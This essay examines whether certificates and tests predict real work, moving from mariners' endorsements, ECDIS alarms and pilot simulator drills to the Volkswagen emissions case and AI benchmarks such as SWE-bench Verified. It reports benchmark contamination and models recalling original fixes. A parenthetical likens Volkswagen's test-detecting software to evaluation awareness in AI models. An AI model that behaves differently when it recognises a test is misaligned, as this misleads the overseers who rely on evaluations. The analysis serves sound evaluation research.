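Britain's Maritime and Coastguard Agency regarded its certificates as "generic to the industry" and required no separate towing endorsement, but in 2013, at the industry's request, it set up a voluntary one as a compromise. Candidates needed 120 days of towing, a completed training record, an oral examination and a practical assessment. The endorsement for helping large ships to berth required another 120 days, and the one for towing at sea required 180 days and at least 12 separate tows. A harbour master could use the endorsement to judge the risk of a job, but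 because nobody needed it to work, an employer in a hurry could ignore it. That seems acceptable for work in which a mistake mainly endangers the company's own property, but it is harder to defend where a tow passes under railway bridges.

### Electronic charts

A mariner's work can also become unfamiliar when the equipment changes, even on the same ship and route. Many ships now navigate by an Electronic Chart Display and Information System (ECDIS), which shows the ship's position on a digital chart and sounds an alarm if the ship is heading for shallow water. The officer defines shallow water by setting a safety contour, a depth line that the ship shouldn't cross. Makers arrange the menus and settings differently, and the Honourable Company of Master Mariners' *ECDIS challenges for the navigator* (2023) describes this lack of standardisation as a continuing problem for seafarers.

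Maritime regulators deal with work that the test did not cover by training officers in two stages. Officers first take a generic course on the electronic chart system (ECDIS). AMSA's *ECDIS familiarisation* explains that they must then become familiar with the make and model on board before they take charge of a watch.

British and Danish accident investigators studied how well this works in practice. MAIB's *Application and usability of ECDIS safety study* followed investigations of groundings since 2008 on ships that navigated mainly by ECDIS, an electronic chart system. The investigators had noticed that officers weren't using it as its designers and the official standards intended. MAIB's *Collaborative study on the application and usability of ECDIS published* says that they interviewed 155 users and observed voyages on 31 ships in European waters in 2018.

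The Danish board, DMAIB, reports that officers who got too many alarms rarely adjusted the settings to keep only the useful ones. Some silenced or disabled the alarms, and others routinely accepted them without checking. Either way, the alarms no longer helped them notice that something was wrong.

Limited knowledge of the system and complicated menus were two of the causes. But some alarms went off whatever the settings, and officers couldn't always set a meaningful safety contour. More familiarization would help with the first two problems but do little about the alarms or the safety contour. The study shows that generic training and familiarization together don't guarantee that officers use the equipment as intended. Because it was qualitative, it doesn't show how often certified officers lack the necessary skill or how many groundings result. A short practical test on the ship's own system,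 such as setting up the alarms for the next passage, would at least reveal which officers can't do it.

### Do these rules reduce accidents?

Neither the Coast Guard's rulemaking documents nor these accident reports contain evidence that a scope limit, endorsement, familiarization rule or recency rule reduced accidents. The Coast Guard published a forecast in 1999. Its staff read investigators' accounts of the fatal towing accidents of 1996 to 1998, and of the 50 most expensive of about 1,500 in which a lack of knowledge or proficiency had played a part. They then estimated the chance that the new rules would have prevented each accident, which was only 20% to 40% even in the most promising cases.

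On that basis, the benefits over ten years were $25 million to $54 million, or 2.6 to 5.5 times the cost. The reform would pay for itself even if it prevented only about 40% of the harm in the lower estimate. This is a reasonable case for trying it, but the probabilities were the judgments of the agency that proposed the rules.

Simply comparing accidents before and after 2001 wouldn't settle the question. The Coast Guard let existing operators exchange their old licences for new ones as masters of towing vessels, usually without a further test. About 13,000 mariners already worked in the trade. If the workforce stayed that size and 320 people entered each year, at most a quarter would have qualified under the new system after ten years. Even if the new training halved a person's risk of an accident, the overall rate would have fallen by only about 12%. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Inspection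 of Towing Vessels* (2016) also brought in inspections and safety management systems, which would obscure any longer trend.

Researchers could instead compare people who qualified in the year before May 2001 with those who qualified in the year after. Both groups would have worked on the same rivers in the same years with similar experience. If they had accidents at the average rate for the trade, each group would have had about 60 accidents involving a lack of knowledge or proficiency over five years. That would give researchers a good chance of detecting a halving of the risk, but not a small improvement. However, people who hurried to qualify under the old rules may have differed from those who waited, which could bias the comparison.

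## What happens when the test is known in advance?

The pilot of the *Mauvilla* failed his written towing test several times before he passed. He may have learned more about towing by then, or only more about the test. If a candidate finds out which forty points of seamanship the examiners will ask about and studies only those, her score rises but her ability to run a ship barely changes.

How much advance knowledge of a test harms a certificate depends partly on who prepares. Suppose coaching raises every candidate's score by half a standard deviation without improving anyone's ability. The ranking stays the same, so scores correlate with later work as well as before. But a passing mark that used to fail the lowest 16% now fails only about 7%. More than half of the people the examiners meant to keep out now pass, and a researcher who looked only at correlations would miss this.

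Unequal coaching also makes the ranking less accurate. Suppose that before coaching, scores correlate at 0.30 with later work performance, the average for job knowledge tests. Coaching then adds points that vary among candidates as much as the original scores did, but are unrelated to those scores or to work performance. The correlation falls to 0.30/√2, or about 0.21.

### Learning, coaching, contamination and cheating

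A cadet who practises every kind of crossing encounter until she handles them well deserves her higher mark because she has learned something. An instructor who tells her that the exercise always involves one ship from starboard at dusk, and that the assessors like an early turn, is coaching her. Some coaching makes a score more accurate. For example, an hour spent learning where the simulator's controls are lets a good officer show her skill.

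In AI research, contamination means that a model's training data included a test's questions or answers, often because the developers collected huge amounts of public text that contained them. A cadet would be in a similar position if she had worked through the examination scenario on a website, believing it to be ordinary practice. Cheating requires an intention to mislead, as when a cadet buys the scenario from an assessor, or a company trains a model on a benchmark's answers and presents the score as evidence of general skill.

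These differences matter when deciding whom to blame. But someone relying on the certificate needs to know how much of the improvement would carry over to tasks outside the test, and an innocent leak can make the certificate as misleading about this as a bribe can.

### A course built around old questions

Emad and Roth (2008) concluded in *Contradictions in the practices of training for and assessment of competency* that assessment had changed the aim of maritime training from learning the skills needed on ships to passing examinations. Emad (2011) describes the case in detail in *Rethinking Adult and Vocational Education*. He followed a nine-week course at a college in western Canada, where 16 working officers were preparing for their second watchkeeping certificate. He filmed classes and interviewed the students and their instructor.

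Transport Canada, the licensing authority, set written papers followed by an oral examination. Candidates didn't have to attend a college. They generally studied alone for the easier papers and enrolled for the ones they found hard, so the college had to get them through the hard papers if it wanted students.

Transport Canada took its examination questions from a bank. One student said the questions hadn't changed in thirty or forty years, apart from the conversion to metric units. The instructor said his students might face an examination put together in 1976, and complained of "teaching history instead of teaching today". When a student objected that the situation in one question was practically impossible, the class discussed possible answers until another student asked which one Transport Canada would prefer. In the final sessions, the class went over old examination questions.

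This is good evidence that a course can turn into preparation for its examination, although it comes from one college. It doesn't show that the officers became worse at their jobs, because Emad didn't measure their performance at sea. He also doesn't claim the system causes accidents. The officers could have learned on board what the course left out, but their sea time was unsupervised, and one of them described himself as just "a body on-board".

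Practical tests can become just as familiar. In *Certifying Navigational Skills*, Sellberg, Lindmark and Lundin cite earlier research by Gekara and colleagues, who found that the scenarios in maritime simulator tests closely resembled those used in training. Sellberg's team also filmed 30 Swedish students who had to cross a simulated Dover Strait as part of a test in using radar. The examiners went onto the bridges during the test to correct eight of the students. They told one that he was crossing too slowly, and he sped up and passed.

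Six of the eight corrected students passed, as did 16 of the other 22. The pass rates were almost the same, even though the examiners had seen something going wrong in the corrected group. With so few students, this similarity could be chance. Still, a certificate earned with an examiner's help is weaker evidence of what an officer will do without that help.

### Pilots who know what is coming

Airline pilots regularly practise emergencies in a simulator, and they usually know roughly which ones to expect. *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015) describes an experiment on how well this training prepares them. In it, the NASA psychologist Steve Casner and the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams gave 18 airline pilots three events that the regular training must cover: a stall, wind shear near the ground and an engine failure on take-off. Each pilot met the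 events both in the familiar training form and when they had no reason to expect them.

When the events came in their familiar form, the pilots responded correctly and almost identically. When the events were unexpected, the pilots' responses were less appropriate and varied widely. A pilot who knows that an engine is about to fail only has to carry out the procedure, but in flight she must first notice that something is wrong and work out what it is. *Effects of unexpected event urgency and flight scenario familiarity on pilot trainees* gives the example of Colgan Air Flight 3407, which crashed in 2009 after its crew wrongly responded to a stall by pulling the stick back.

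Another possible explanation is that the pilots in the experiment recognised the problem but lost their composure. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, warns that a startled pilot may discard well-learned procedures and do the first thing that comes to mind. Which explanation is right matters to instructors, who have to decide whether to get pilots used to surprises in general or teach them to recognise particular failures.

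In an experiment in the Netherlands, 20 airline pilots flew a simulated light aircraft with two propellers, quite unlike the airliners they were used to. They practised 14 short runs in which an engine or the rudder failed. Half of them knew which failure was coming and repeated it several times before moving on. The other half practised the failures in mixed order, with changing winds and timing, and at first knew only that something would go wrong.

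All 20 pilots then flew a circuit in which one engine lost much of its power and the rudder later lost most of its effect. Nine of the ten with varied practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable practice. But the two groups performed similarly when the airspeed indicator failed, a surprise unrelated to anything they had practised. Varied practice therefore seems to have taught the pilots how the aircraft behaved rather than how to stay calm in any emergency.

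The groups were small, and because the test came soon after the practice, nobody knows how long the advantage would last. During practice, the varied group took longer to identify some of the failures, so an examiner who graded those runs on speed would have preferred the other pilots, who later did worse on the test.

### Cars that were clean in the laboratory

Before a manufacturer can sell a new type of car in the European Union, a national authority has to approve it. Testers examine a representative car, and the approval covers every car of that type. In the test used until 2017, the car stood on rollers and followed a fixed pattern of speeds for about twenty minutes. Manufacturers knew the pattern and could legally design their cars for it.

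The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, compared official carbon dioxide figures with drivers' own fuel records. Real emissions were about 8% higher than the official figures for cars sold in 2001 and about 40% higher for those sold in 2017. Drivers' habits are unlikely to have changed enough to explain the increase in the gap.

Nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs, were worse. In 2014 the same organisation found that modern diesel cars emitted on average about seven times the legal limit on the road. A year later Volkswagen admitted to outright cheating: its software detected when a car was on a test and only then turned the pollution controls fully on. (AI researchers have a similar worry about evaluation awareness, an AI model's recognition that it is being tested.)

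From September 2017, new types of car had to pass a test on public roads for nitrogen oxides and particles. Carbon dioxide was still measured in the laboratory, but in a longer and more varied test than before. Diesel cars approved under the road test emitted far less nitrogen oxide in everyday driving. The gap between official and real-world carbon dioxide emissions shrank at first, to about 8% for cars registered in Germany in 2018, but it had grown to about 14% by 2022. Since 2021, all new cars in the EU have carried meters that record their fuel use. In the European Commission's first results from these meters, the gap was about 20% for petrol and diesel cars registered in 2021. The German and EU estimates aren't directly comparable because they use different methods.

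The on-road test probably caused much of the fall in nitrogen oxides, though regulators also watched manufacturers more closely after the scandal. Engineers still designed cars to pass the test, but the cheapest way to pass was now usually to build a car that was cleaner on the road.

### AI benchmarks with public answers

SWE-bench tests how well AI models repair real software. Its makers collected problems reported in 12 open-source Python projects, along with the programmers' fixes. A model receives the report and the unrepaired code and writes its own change. The change passes if the repaired software satisfies a set of automatic tests that the model hasn't seen, though the project's maintainers might still reject it.

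In 2024 OpenAI had experts review 1,699 of the problems and kept 500, which became SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented the set as a more reliable measure of how well models solve real software problems. As part of its safety framework, the company also uses such results to assess how far its models can act without supervision.

By February 2026 the best score was 80.9%, and OpenAI advised developers to stop using the benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of its older models hadn't consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them:

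| Flaw | Share of the 138 problems |
|---|---|
| Tests insist on details that the report doesn't mention, such as the name of a function | 35.5% |
| Tests check for features that the report doesn't ask for | 18.8% |
| Other flaws | 5.1% |

That makes 82 problems, or about 16% of the whole benchmark. The true share may be higher, because the audit didn't cover problems the older model usually solved. A model can also pass for the wrong reason.

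The audit also looked for contamination. OpenAI had one model question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per problem to see what they could reproduce from memory. All three reproduced the original fix or the exact wording of the report for some problems. Google's model did so for one problem when given only the problem's identification number.

Unstated test requirements and prior exposure to the solutions make each other worse. If a test requires a function name that the problem description never mentions, a good programmer will probably fail it, but a model that has seen the original fix can pass. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible, worth about six percentage points on the benchmark. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that the description didn't specify. The model's written reasoning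 included the parameter and the approximate software version that introduced it.

OpenAI doesn't estimate how much contamination raised scores overall. Flawed tests lower scores and memorised answers raise them, so the 80.9% score could overstate or understate skill. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* points out that OpenAI may have a strategic reason to discredit a benchmark on which rivals look good. An independent audit would therefore be useful, but OpenAI published examples that anyone can check, including some from its own model.

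Comparing results on public problems with results on new ones gives a better idea of how much knowing a test in advance raises scores. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues at the company Scale AI wrote about 1,200 new school arithmetic problems to match a popular public benchmark in style and difficulty. Some models scored up to about 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, and models that had apparently memorised more of the old ones tended to drop further. The strongest models hardly dropped. These models are now out of date, but the result shows that a model that has seen a benchmark can still have the skill the benchmark is meant to measure.

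OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, in which its probes had found less contamination. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A second audit then classified about 30% of the tasks as broken, and the company withdrew its recommendation.

If no model could pass a broken task, the highest possible score would be about 70%. OpenAI's automated review found that only 4.1% of the benchmark's tasks had tests that were too easy to pass, so the models must have passed at least some tasks that were broken in other ways. The score alone can't show whether they inferred the missing requirements from nearby code, which is a real skill, or remembered them, which isn't much use on new software.

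### When teaching to the test does no harm

Many instructors would reply that there is nothing wrong with teaching to a good test. If the test is to bring a ship safely through heavy traffic, a cadet who prepares for it learns to do that. The Canadian officers supported this view. They had little good to say about the written examinations, but they valued the short practical courses, in which instructors judged them while they did the work, often in a simulator. One said that what he learned on such a course had "kept me off the rocks". That is an opinion rather than a measurement, but the fall in nitrogen oxides after the on-road test also supports the instructors' view.

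Preparing for a test that resembles the work can build useful skills, but candidates can also memorise the answers. SWE-bench uses faults from real software, so it resembles the work more closely than most examinations do, and memorisation still undermined it. The pilots' emergency drills were also realistic, except that everyone knew what was coming. For preparation to be harmless, a test needs to be as unpredictable as the work, as well as having similar tasks. Even then, candidates may neglect skills that the test leaves out. A ship's officer whose college spends all its time on handling traffic will be good at that but may never have practised anchoring.

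### Secret, varied and refreshed tests

The obvious remedy is to keep the questions secret, as the US Navy did when it made its officers agree in writing not to reveal the traffic-lane scenario. Secrecy works for a test that a few hundred people take within weeks, but when an exam runs for years, candidates pass on its questions. Suppose an exam has 100 questions, and each candidate remembers five at random and tells the next class. After 16 candidates, the size of the Canadian class, more than half the questions would have been passed on, and after 60, about 95%.

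Keeping a benchmark private also makes its mistakes harder to find, because outsiders can't check it for unfair tests and have to trust whoever runs it. An independent body could hold the questions and let auditors inspect them, but a company that runs its models on its own computers during the test may still be able to record the questions.

Writing new questions fixes a leak only for a while. When Canadian candidates heard that Transport Canada was writing a new set, one predicted that everyone would have those too in twenty years. Replacing some of the questions every year would be better than replacing all of them once a generation, but someone has to pay for it and make sure that each year's exam is no easier than the last. A very large question bank needs replacing less often, because a candidate who could answer, say, 5,000 questions from every part of the subject would have learned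 a good deal of seamanship, even if she had studied only to pass.

Varying the tasks helps most in practical tests, because candidates can know what kind of problem to expect and still have to solve it. An authority could publish the list of hazards and change the ships, the weather and the timing for each officer. Some officers would then get easier versions than others, which is one reason authorities standardise tests. Each candidate would therefore need several exercises to even out the luck. That seems worth the extra simulator time for a licence to take charge of a ship.

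An authority can also measure how much its test has leaked by mixing a few unseen questions into each exam. It would first have to check that the old and new questions are equally hard by testing candidates who have seen neither set. If candidates then averaged 85% on the old questions and 65% on the new ones, exposure would account for about 20 points, and the authority should base its passing decisions on the new questions.

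## Do AI benchmark scores reflect one general ability or many separate ones?

A benchmark can be secret, varied and up to date and still cover only a small part of the work. SWE-bench, for example, contains only repairs to Python software. Its scores are useful to a company that wants a model to check contracts only if models that are good at repairing software also tend to be good at checking contracts. A few benchmarks can predict performance on many tasks if one ability lies behind most scores, but if each kind of work needs its own ability, a separate test is needed for each use.

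### The case for one ability

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, compares how models rank on different benchmarks and finds a median correlation of 0.73 between two benchmarks. The median is 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for two in different categories. Two eleven-task tests in the US Navy's engine rooms would also correlate at about 0.72, but both would contain only engine-room work.

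Researchers can use factor analysis to look for a small number of hidden quantities, or factors, that would produce the correlations they observe. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed a single general intelligence to explain this pattern. Krakauer (2026) notes in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that one general dimension typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in people's scores.

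For AI models the share is usually higher. In 2024 the psychologists David Ilić and Gilles Gignac reported that a general factor accounted for about 66% of the variation in 591 language models' scores on 12 tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on 10 benchmarks. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found 79% for 96 configurations, each a recent model at one setting of reasoning effort. Four of the 12 benchmarks in that study imitate paid work or multi-step tasks with tools.

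In a more demanding test, Zhu removed each of the four work-like benchmarks in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven. A simple average accounted for 77% of the variation. Using three factors instead raised this to 81%, so the average had missed a little, but the gain reversed when Zhu used methods based on decision trees. The eleven always included three work-like benchmarks, so the result doesn't show how well academic questions alone would have predicted the scores.

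Other researchers have counted more factors. One team found three among 29 models and another found eight among 60. Zhu points out that the number depends heavily on the rule for deciding when a factor is too small to count. His own three factors were strongly correlated with one another, so they looked more like aspects of one ability than three separate abilities.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

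If one ability explains most scores, it should be possible to put all models on one scale, including models that have never taken the same test. Epoch AI does this with its Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. Each model has a capability *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

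A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If the slope is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty should score 73%, and a model two units above it should score 88%. If the slope is 3, a model one unit above the difficulty should already score 95%, so the benchmark can separate models only within a narrow range of capability.

A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit the known scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairings. Models tested on both an old benchmark and a new one make it possible to compare models tested on only one of them. The index now combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI, which sets the scale so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 is at 150.

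Ho and colleagues say they used a single number for simplicity, and acknowledge that no single number can fully describe a model's capabilities. Still, their estimates agree well with a different kind of measurement, the time horizon used by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The capability estimates accounted for 85% of the variation in time horizons on a logarithmic scale, compared with 62% for a typical single benchmark.

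The largest prediction errors suggest that developers specialise. Claude models did better than their general capability predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which includes images. Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low index despite being very capable in its own field. A low index is therefore a poor reason to refuse a model a certificate limited to one field.

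### Why scores rise together

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* gives two possible explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all.

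Past benchmark scores would look much the same whether AI models had one general ability or many separate ones. Suppose a developer has one team working on chess and another on translation, and both make progress every year. Over ten years of models, chess and translation scores would correlate strongly even if neither team's work helped the other.

Krakauer explains why models are an unusual population for this kind of analysis. The people psychologists test are more or less independent of one another, whereas each new model is an attempt to improve on earlier ones. Models also learn from overlapping collections of text, and their developers know which benchmarks will be used to test them.

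Release date accounts for about half of the variation in Zhu's general factor. When he removed the effect of date from every benchmark, the first factor's share of the variation that benchmarks have in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, though his sample was too small to be sure that it fell at all. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, made a similar adjustment for model size among openly available models, and the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Both adjustments probably also remove some real differences in ability, because newer and larger models are better. Substantial shared variation remains after each adjustment, so the general factor isn't just a by-product of size or date.

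Epoch AI found what it calls weak evidence for the contingent world. Besides the general dimension, its analysis found a weak second one, on which models score highly if they are good at multi-step tasks but poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on this dimension were all versions of Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on coding and similar work, and this did not make its models exceptional at mathematics.

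The reason abilities improve together matters most when judging an unusual model. If they improve together only because developers work on all of them, a general score is a reasonable guide to a model built in the usual way, but it could be badly misleading for a model whose developer didn't work on some of them.

### Why correlations shrink among leading models

Most of these correlations cover models of very different strength. GPT-2, from 2019, would score lower than any recent model on almost any benchmark, and including both weak and strong models raises the correlation. Someone choosing between leading models needs to know how closely benchmark scores correlate among those models alone.

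Suppose two benchmarks correlate at 0.90 over all models, and the leading models' scores on the first benchmark have only a quarter of the full spread. The formula that corrects examination results for range restriction also works in this direction, with *U* equal to 1/4:

0.90 × 0.25 / √(1 + 0.81 × (0.0625 − 1)) ≈ 0.46

Across all models, scores on the first benchmark account for 81% of the variation in scores on the second. In a group with a quarter of the spread on the first benchmark, this shared variation shrinks to a sixteenth, or about 5 points, while the other 19 points stay the same. The first benchmark therefore accounts for only about a fifth of the variation within that group.

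| Spread of the group (all models = 1) | A correlation of 0.90 becomes | A correlation of 0.73 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.72 | 0.47 |
| 1/4 | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| 1/10 | 0.20 | 0.11 |

The calculation assumes that models' particular strengths and weaknesses vary as much among the leaders as among other models. If so, the first benchmark predicts a leading model's score on the second with the same margin of error as for any other model, but it is a poor guide to which leading model will do better. A certifying authority that only needs to know whether a model reaches a fixed standard can therefore rely on a general score more than a buyer comparing close rivals can.

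*The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) reports an apparently contradictory correlation of 0.72 between SWE-bench Verified and GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, among 34 leading models. But those models' scores on SWE-bench Verified ranged from about 17% to 81%, so many of them were not close rivals. In the data that Ho and colleagues used, the ten most capable models were within about 0.2 units of one another, whereas GPT-5 was 1.25 units above Claude 2.0. Krakauer reports that the general dimension's share fell from 92% among models from 2023 and early 2024 to 64% among models released from September 2024, but his last group contained only four models.

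The order at the top of a ranking also changes easily with the method used to produce it. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, analysed more than 4,000 entries on a public leaderboard for open models. They re-ranked the entries by estimated general ability, adjusting for factors such as who had submitted each model and how developers had tuned it. About 90% of the models in the top tenth stayed there, but only one of those in the top 1% remained in the top 1%. *BenchScope* (2026) reports that across 10,000 random weightings of six benchmarks, the leading model changed in 38% of cases, and 23 different models came first at least once.

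### Uneven levels of ability

Models can be much better at one kind of work than another even if their scores on the two are perfectly correlated. When METR compared time horizons across domains in July 2025, the best models' horizons ranged from about 50 to more than 200 minutes on software, mathematics and science questions. Their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen and clicking, although they were growing at a similar rate.

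If a series of models had a horizon of 100 minutes for software and 2 minutes for using a screen, and both doubled every four months, the horizons a year later would be 800 and 16 minutes. Factor analysis would attribute the two abilities to a single factor because they rose at the same rate. But the newest model still couldn't be trusted with a half-hour job on a screen, and an authority that certified it for office work based on its programming would be making a serious mistake.

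METR's figures are now out of date, but a model's rank on newer measures still doesn't establish its level of ability. Epoch AI now publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cyber security, all scaled to match its general index. A model with a general index of 155 and a mathematics index of 160 is therefore better at mathematics than is usual for models with that general index. The figures don't show whether it is better at mathematics than at writing software, or good enough at either for a particular job.

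Ability can also be uneven within a subject. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026) discusses what some researchers call "jagged intelligence". Models that could solve research-level mathematics problems have also ranked 9.11 above 9.9. Such errors may disappear in the next version, but an average score doesn't show where the next error will occur.

### Do benchmarks measure what their labels promise?

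An authority that doesn't trust a general score could choose a benchmark for each ability it cares about, such as reasoning or avoiding bias. That works only if each benchmark measures the ability named in its label. Desai, Truong and colleagues checked this for 56 benchmarks, using 53 models, in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (September 2026).

Desai and colleagues adapted two ideas that the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske introduced in 1959. Tests of the same thing should agree (convergent validity), and they should agree more than tests of different things do (discriminant validity). Desai's team grouped 17 benchmarks under four capabilities, including knowledge and reasoning, and 39 under seven safety concepts, including bias and refusal of harmful requests. They dropped eight benchmarks that couldn't rank models reliably, then correlated the model rankings for every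 pair of the remaining benchmarks.

Capability benchmarks with the same label agreed well, but benchmarks with different labels often agreed just as well, except for those on summarization. The researchers also tried to predict models' answers to individual questions, first assuming one ability behind both benchmarks in a pair and then assuming two. For knowledge and reasoning, assuming a second ability hardly improved the predictions.

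Knowledge and reasoning may still be different abilities. The models ranged from very small to very large, and Desai and colleagues didn't remove the effect of general ability, which can hide finer distinctions. But an authority can't assume that a high score on a reasoning benchmark reflects reasoning in particular.

Rankings of models on different safety benchmarks for the same concept, such as bias, refusal or the detection of unsafe content, often had near-zero or negative correlations. This weak agreement doesn't prove that the benchmarks are badly made, because some of these concepts may cover several distinct things. But a "low bias" result on one benchmark may be a poor predictor of the result on another.

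*Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) examines whether leading models are too similar for bias tests to separate. Adding six weaker models to ten leading ones made most of the tests more consistent. In one test, the correlation between the two halves rose from 0.39 to 0.71. However, agreement between different tests' rankings of all sixteen models was only 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. Similarity among the leading models explains some of the noise within each test but not the disagreement between tests.

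Desai and colleagues also found that how a benchmark is scored can matter more than its subject. Benchmarks that used another AI model to mark the answers tended to produce similar rankings, even if they had different labels. The Navy assessors' marks for different skills in one simulator run had a similar weakness.

BBQ is a widely used bias benchmark, but that label can mislead because its scores also seem to reflect reasoning ability. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. When models were ranked by accuracy on BBQ, the order resembled their rankings on reasoning benchmarks more than those on other bias benchmarks. A developer could therefore raise a model's score by improving its reasoning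 without reducing its bias.

Benchmark labels sometimes do identify separate abilities. Benchmarks of refusal check whether a model turns down harmful requests, and benchmarks of over-refusal check whether it also turns down harmless ones. Models that ranked high on one kind had a strong tendency to rank low on the other, as the benchmarks' designers would expect. Assuming separate abilities also predicted the models' answers clearly better than assuming a shared one.

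### What 445 benchmark papers reported

Many of these problems begin when researchers design a benchmark. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Twenty-nine experts recorded what each benchmark was supposed to measure, how its designers chose the tasks and what evidence they gave.

| Practice | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
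|---|---|
| Defined what they measured | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Used random sampling for at least some tasks | 17.1% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

Almost half of the definitions were of contested concepts, such as harmlessness. About six in ten benchmarks had no definition or a contested one. Without a definition, a designer can't say which tasks belong to the domain, and so can't sample them fairly. A maritime authority would have the same problem if it set an examination in "seamanship" without a job analysis.

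The review measured what papers reported, and a benchmark can work well even if its designers published no evidence that it does. Also, when two reviewers coded the same paper, they agreed only moderately. But anyone who relies on a benchmark for a certificate needs that evidence, and the papers for nearly half of these benchmarks contained none.

### Examinations written for people

Bean and colleagues found that 38.2% of the benchmarks reused material from earlier benchmarks or human examinations. Examinations are attractive because experts have already written and checked the questions, and people's scores provide a comparison. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) cites a 2023 news report that OpenAI's GPT-4 had outscored 90% of bar exam takers.

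An examination for people can leave out most of what the work requires, because examiners can assume that candidates have many of the untested skills. A deck officer's written papers don't check whether she can tell a ship from a cloud or remember an instruction for an hour, since nearly everyone who can answer questions on ship stability can do both. She must also have spent time at sea. Similarly, the doctors whose examination scores predicted their patients' results had all treated patients under supervision. Researchers established the link between knowing the answers and having the untested skills by studying people, but a model may have learned the answers without those skills.

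Nguyen describes image-recognition systems that were much better at recognising cows on grass than on a beach, because they had partly learned to recognise the grass. A test that showed cows only in meadows would work well for a child, and its designers would be unlikely to think of adding a beach.

Bean and colleagues point out that the AIME, an American school mathematics competition, doesn't allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A pupil who can solve them can almost certainly multiply larger numbers, given time. Language models have struggled with larger numbers, so a good AIME score wouldn't predict how they handle them. A model with access to a calculator could avoid this difficulty, so the same score can support different conclusions about a model depending on whether it has one. Small changes in wording can also alter a model's answer, but human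 examinations rarely test for this by repeating a question in different words.

Failure is also harder to interpret in a model than in a person. An officer who fails an easy exercise probably lacks the skill, but a model may fail because it gives the right answer in a form that the scoring program doesn't accept. Four of the benchmarks that Desai and colleagues dropped ranked models differently than an earlier project had, probably because of how the models formatted their answers.

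Human exams can still be useful for testing models, but the evidence that they predict performance has to come from models. In Zhu's data, a mix of benchmarks that included exam-style questions predicted scores on work-like tasks quite well. If a maritime authority wanted to certify automatic navigation systems with its exam on the collision rules, it would have to give the exam to many such systems and check whether the high scorers were better at keeping clear of other ships.

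## Do AI systems that score well in tests do as well in real work?

Researchers have compared the test scores of several types of AI system with the judgments of people who do the work or with patient outcomes. Many of the scores overstated how useful the systems would be, but a few were good predictors. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) collects 28 cases from education, healthcare, software and law in which systems that did well in tests disappointed people in use. Such a collection can't show how common these disappointments are, but it helps identify their causes.

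A test score may fail to predict performance in real work because the test contains the wrong tasks or its scoring rule rewards results that nobody would use. Users may also get worse results from a system than its testers did. Data may differ from one hospital to another, and the system or its users may change after the test.

### Code that passes its tests

A fix that passes the automated tests in SWE-bench Verified may still not satisfy the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept. They also want the code to be readable, follow the project's conventions and not break anything else.

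METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares test results with maintainers' judgments. METR took fixes for 95 problems from three projects, written by five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. It paid four current maintainers to review every fix that had passed the tests, without telling them whether a person or a model had written it.

METR's counts imply that the models passed the tests in about 56% of their attempts, but the maintainers would have accepted only about 21%. However, when METR showed the maintainers 47 repairs that people had written and the projects had already accepted, they accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68, which raises the average to a little over 30% and leaves a gap of 24 percentage points.

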